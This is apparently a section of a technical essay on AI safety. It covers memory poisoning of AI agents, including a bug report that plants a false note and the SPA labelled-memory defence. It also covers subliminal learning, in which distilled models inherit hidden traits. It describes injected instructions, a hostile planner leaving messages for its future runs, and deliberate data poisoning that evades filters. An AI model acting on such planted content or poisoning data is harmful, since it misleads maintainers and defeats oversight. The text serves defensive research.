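If the date library's agent can read only public code and bug reports, it has no secret to leak, and the maintainers can leave the variable names and test dates it chose unchanged. They still need evidence for the one-bit decision whether to merge the patch. Hidden patterns in the patch could also matter if a developer later trains another model on it, because a model can acquire traits from data that looks ordinary to people.

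## Outputs that later models read or are trained on

An accomplice can't read a message hidden in the date library's variable names without knowing which names the agent could have chosen, but a later model may not need that knowledge to be affected by the agent's output. It may follow a sentence in the agent's notes that a maintainer skimmed over. If a developer trains it on the agent's work, training fits it to whatever patterns the work contains, including ones that no reviewer or filter noticed.

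The effect can also come long after the maintainers accept the handoff. A note can go unread for weeks, and a patch may enter a training set a year later, when nobody would connect the new model's behaviour with that patch.

### A note that outlives its run

Suppose the agent that handles bug reports keeps notes between runs. A stranger's report leads it to write, "Maintainers have agreed that imported dates don't need the range check." The operator destroys the agent's environment, but the note stays in the agent's memory. A month later, a more privileged agent that can merge small changes opens the same memory, finds the note among genuine ones about the project, and removes the check. Filtering the bug reports that reach the privileged agent would not have prevented this, because it never read one.

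The note was dangerous because the memory kept no record that a stranger could have influenced the note's content. A designer can keep notes from less trusted runs in storage that privileged runs never read, as GitHub's cache memory does with separate branches. Alternatively, the designer can give each note a label that restricts what a later run may do with it.

GitHub Agentic Workflows also has comment memory, which keeps an agent's notes in a comment on an issue or pull request. A privileged job writes the notes, and people can read and correct them. But the integrity branches separate only the cache folder, so they don't protect a later run that reads the comment.

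According to GitHub, a footer on content that an agent creates can identify the workflow and run it came from. An agent might imitate such a footer, so a program should check the origin against a trusted record. GitHub's policies can also list trusted users and bots. If all the project's agents post from one account and the maintainers list it as trusted, a note based on a stranger's report could be trusted as much as one based on merged code.

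### Labelled memory in SPA

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an assistant that labels everything it remembers. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and save the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice. The instruction could mislead the planner if the planner reads the stored invoice. Even if the planner never reads it, the account number could misdirect the payment.

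SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its security label, and a description for the planner. The description gives the format of the result, the request that produced it, and a short statement of its purpose and meaning. The planner writes that statement before any tool runs, so it can't contain text from the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner recognises the invoice from its description and writes a complete plan, which in simplified form is:

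```
invoice = retrieve(stored_result_7)
pay(account = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

A program checks the plan before running any of it. The `retrieve` step restores the invoice's original label along with its value. If C stands for confidentiality and I for integrity, data may go from a source s to a destination d only when

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(s) ≥ I(d).

C is the most confidential data a destination may receive, and I is the lowest integrity it accepts. The invoice came from outside, so its integrity is too low for the payment tool, and SPA rejects the plan. The planner gets no second attempt, because repeated feedback could help it turn an unsafe plan into one that passes.

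SPA also covers some of the implicit flows that FIDES leaves out. If a plan makes a payment only when an email contains a certain word, the payment step inherits the email's label, even if the amount and recipient come from the user.

The same rule would stop the user from paying a legitimate invoice. Girrens and Wang suggest that a future version could allow endorsement after an explicit check, which might be the user confirming the account number.

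To test memory, Girrens and Wang turned the 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The planner was GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model:

| Arrangement | Utility without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner reads descriptions only, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

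Hiding the stored values did little harm. Without label checks, the planner retrieved a result from the right earlier request in 95.4% of the cases where that request had saved one. The checks were much more disruptive, stopping about 45% of runs. In an optional mode that also hid the descriptions of the installed tools, SPA completed at most 12.6% of tasks, mainly because it often couldn't match the resulting plans to real tools.

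These tests provide little evidence about poisoned memory. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even against the planner that could read every stored value, so the labels had very few attacks to stop. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks only weakly test delayed poisoning. The better argument for SPA is that its rules keep stored instructions from reaching the planner, however persuasive they are.

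SPA is not designed for a hostile planner. The descriptions include free text that one planner writes and a later one reads, so a hostile model could leave instructions there for its own future runs. Replacing that text with choices from a fixed list would leave much less room for such instructions.

### Subliminal learning

Labels are much less useful once a developer trains a model on the data, because training mixes the influence of every item into the same weights. If a developer combined labels as FIDES does, a single untrusted item would make the whole model untrusted.

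Developers often train a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model, a process called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that has no apparent connection with the trait. They named this effect subliminal learning. *Nature* published their study on 15 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

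van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the original experiment and repeat part of it. The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher for unrelated material, such as continuations of lists of random numbers. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written reasoning.
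3. They remove anything that refers to the trait.
4. They train a student on what remains. The student starts as a copy of the model from which they made the teacher.
5. They ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

The student tends to name the teacher's favourite animal. As a control, Cloud and colleagues trained a second student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to rule out that training on any list of numbers makes a model more likely to name owls. They found that misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student.

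van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and then tried other traits. In their most striking example, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher favoured Trump did so in about 78%. Both students started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But the effect was uneven. Some students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed at all.

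A filter would have trouble finding this signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One-digit numbers transmitted animal preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a signal. Limiting how much each item can carry does little when there are so many items. A training set of 10,000 answers with ten digits each can carry up to about 332,000 bits, while a choice among ten animals takes only 3.3 bits.

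### Why the starting model matters

In the original study, students rarely acquired the trait when the teacher came from a different model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theorem from that study that helps to explain this. If the teacher and student share a starting point, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about.

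The reason is easiest to see when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let d be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η then changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJd. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

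d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

The result can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher. The step may include whatever part of d makes the teacher love owls, even though the outputs are only numbers. If the teacher started from a different model, d isn't small and the argument fails.

The theorem doesn't predict how strong the trait will be after many steps. It also doesn't directly cover the common experiment in which the teacher and student have the same weights and differ only in their prompts, because d is then zero.

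*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The prompt to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector to the teacher. The vector also slightly changes which random numbers the teacher picks. The student learns to imitate those changes by developing a similar vector, which then affects its answers about animals.

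When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher as it generated the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Cancelling the student's version of the vector removed more than half of the trait. The explanation also accounts for traits that don't transfer. Four of the 16 animal preferences had vectors that couldn't change the original model's answers, and students acquired none of those four. A different model represents owls differently, so it doesn't learn a preference for owls from the vector's side effects on the numbers.

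Earlier work looked for the signal in the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes one finding that raising a model's probability of "owl" also raises its probability of "087". Another study traced the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer. This result is compatible with the steering explanation, since a vector could make the choices differ.

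### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on training with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights alone and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the addition can be. With Qwen, students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead, the animal preferences they tested didn't transfer. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full training in three small open models.

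The prompt mattered as much as the rank. The rank-32 student's figure was 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. A developer who tests a model with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the strongest original results had the same weakness. Cloud and colleagues obtained them through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI didn't disclose the service's training method and has since withdrawn the service for the models they used.

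The signal also appears to remain in the data when a student doesn't respond to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would make the original model likely to produce a given set of numbers. SALVE recovered a prompt naming the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. It also worked on data from Llama models, whose students had shown almost no change. These students acquired the preference when the researchers added a few meaningless tokens to their system prompt, or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers. A model that seems immune under one training method may therefore be vulnerable under another.

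Traits can sometimes pass between models that don't share a starting model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use ordinary-looking text to plant a preference in models from other families, and that the effect survives filtering and paraphrasing. Hu, Koyejo and Potts found similar transfer between unrelated models when someone had selected existing training examples to favour a trait, without writing any new text.

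### Precautions for training data

Developers should record which model produced each item and which model that one was built from, since a student built from the same starting point is most at risk of accidental trait transfer. They should also record the producing model's own teachers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait that reaches the first student fades slowly over later generations but remains present.

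The evidence for keeping such records is mostly indirect. Like provenance for patches, they help mainly after an incident, when a developer who discovers a bad teacher model needs to find the models trained on its outputs. They are also easy to lose. For example, a developer who collects the date library's patches from the public internet may see only the name of the maintainer who merged them.

It also makes sense to avoid training a privileged model on the outputs of an untrusted model built from the same starting model. If the date library's agent turned out to be hostile, its developer shouldn't train a successor from that starting model on the agent's old patches, even those that passed every test. The experiments with small models support this as a precaution against accidental transfer, although most used simple traits and artificial data. Training an unrelated model instead gives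 weaker protection against someone who deliberately designs or selects the data. The rule is also hard to follow, because developers commonly use one generation of models to train the next.

The data may look harmless, so developers also have to test the trained model. Nief and colleagues' results suggest testing it with both the prompts from training and other prompts. The tests should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. Comparing the student with a second one trained on similar data from a trusted teacher would show which changes come from training in general.

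Such tests have a mixed record. When Draganov and colleagues directly questioned models with a planted preference, a judging model flagged something odd in every case but also flagged 30% of the results from a clean model. An automated auditing tool barely distinguished the models with the preference from the clean one. Direct questioning did much worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

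Developers usually don't know which trait to look for. SALVE can suggest one from the data, though its descriptions sometimes include invented details. The experiments also used only data with a deliberately planted signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that the changes training would make to a model can also point towards the teacher's trait, which might help developers check data.

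Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the trained weights. Their method, STIFLE, trains separate copies of a model on different types of data from one teacher. The copies learn different skills depending on their data, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change every copy in much the same way. STIFLE therefore favours changes that are consistent across the copies, rather than changes that are large but inconsistent.

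Suppose four copies move by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 units in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 10, 2 and 10 units in the direction of a skill. The average movement is larger for the skill (6) than for the trait (1). But dividing each average by the variance across the copies gives 100 for the trait (1 / 0.01) and 0.375 for the skill (6 / 16), so the trait now scores higher. The developer can exaggerate the change along the trait direction to see what it does, then remove it.

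STIFLE recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying them in advance, and removing them hardly affected the model's performance. But it always returns some direction, so a person still has to decide whether the direction represents a harmful trait. It can also miss a trait that only some of the data transmits. Egan and colleagues regard this as mostly harmless because such a trait is unlikely to appear reliably in the student. That is less reassuring if the teacher is hostile, because an attack could rely on a trait that appears only in rare circumstances.
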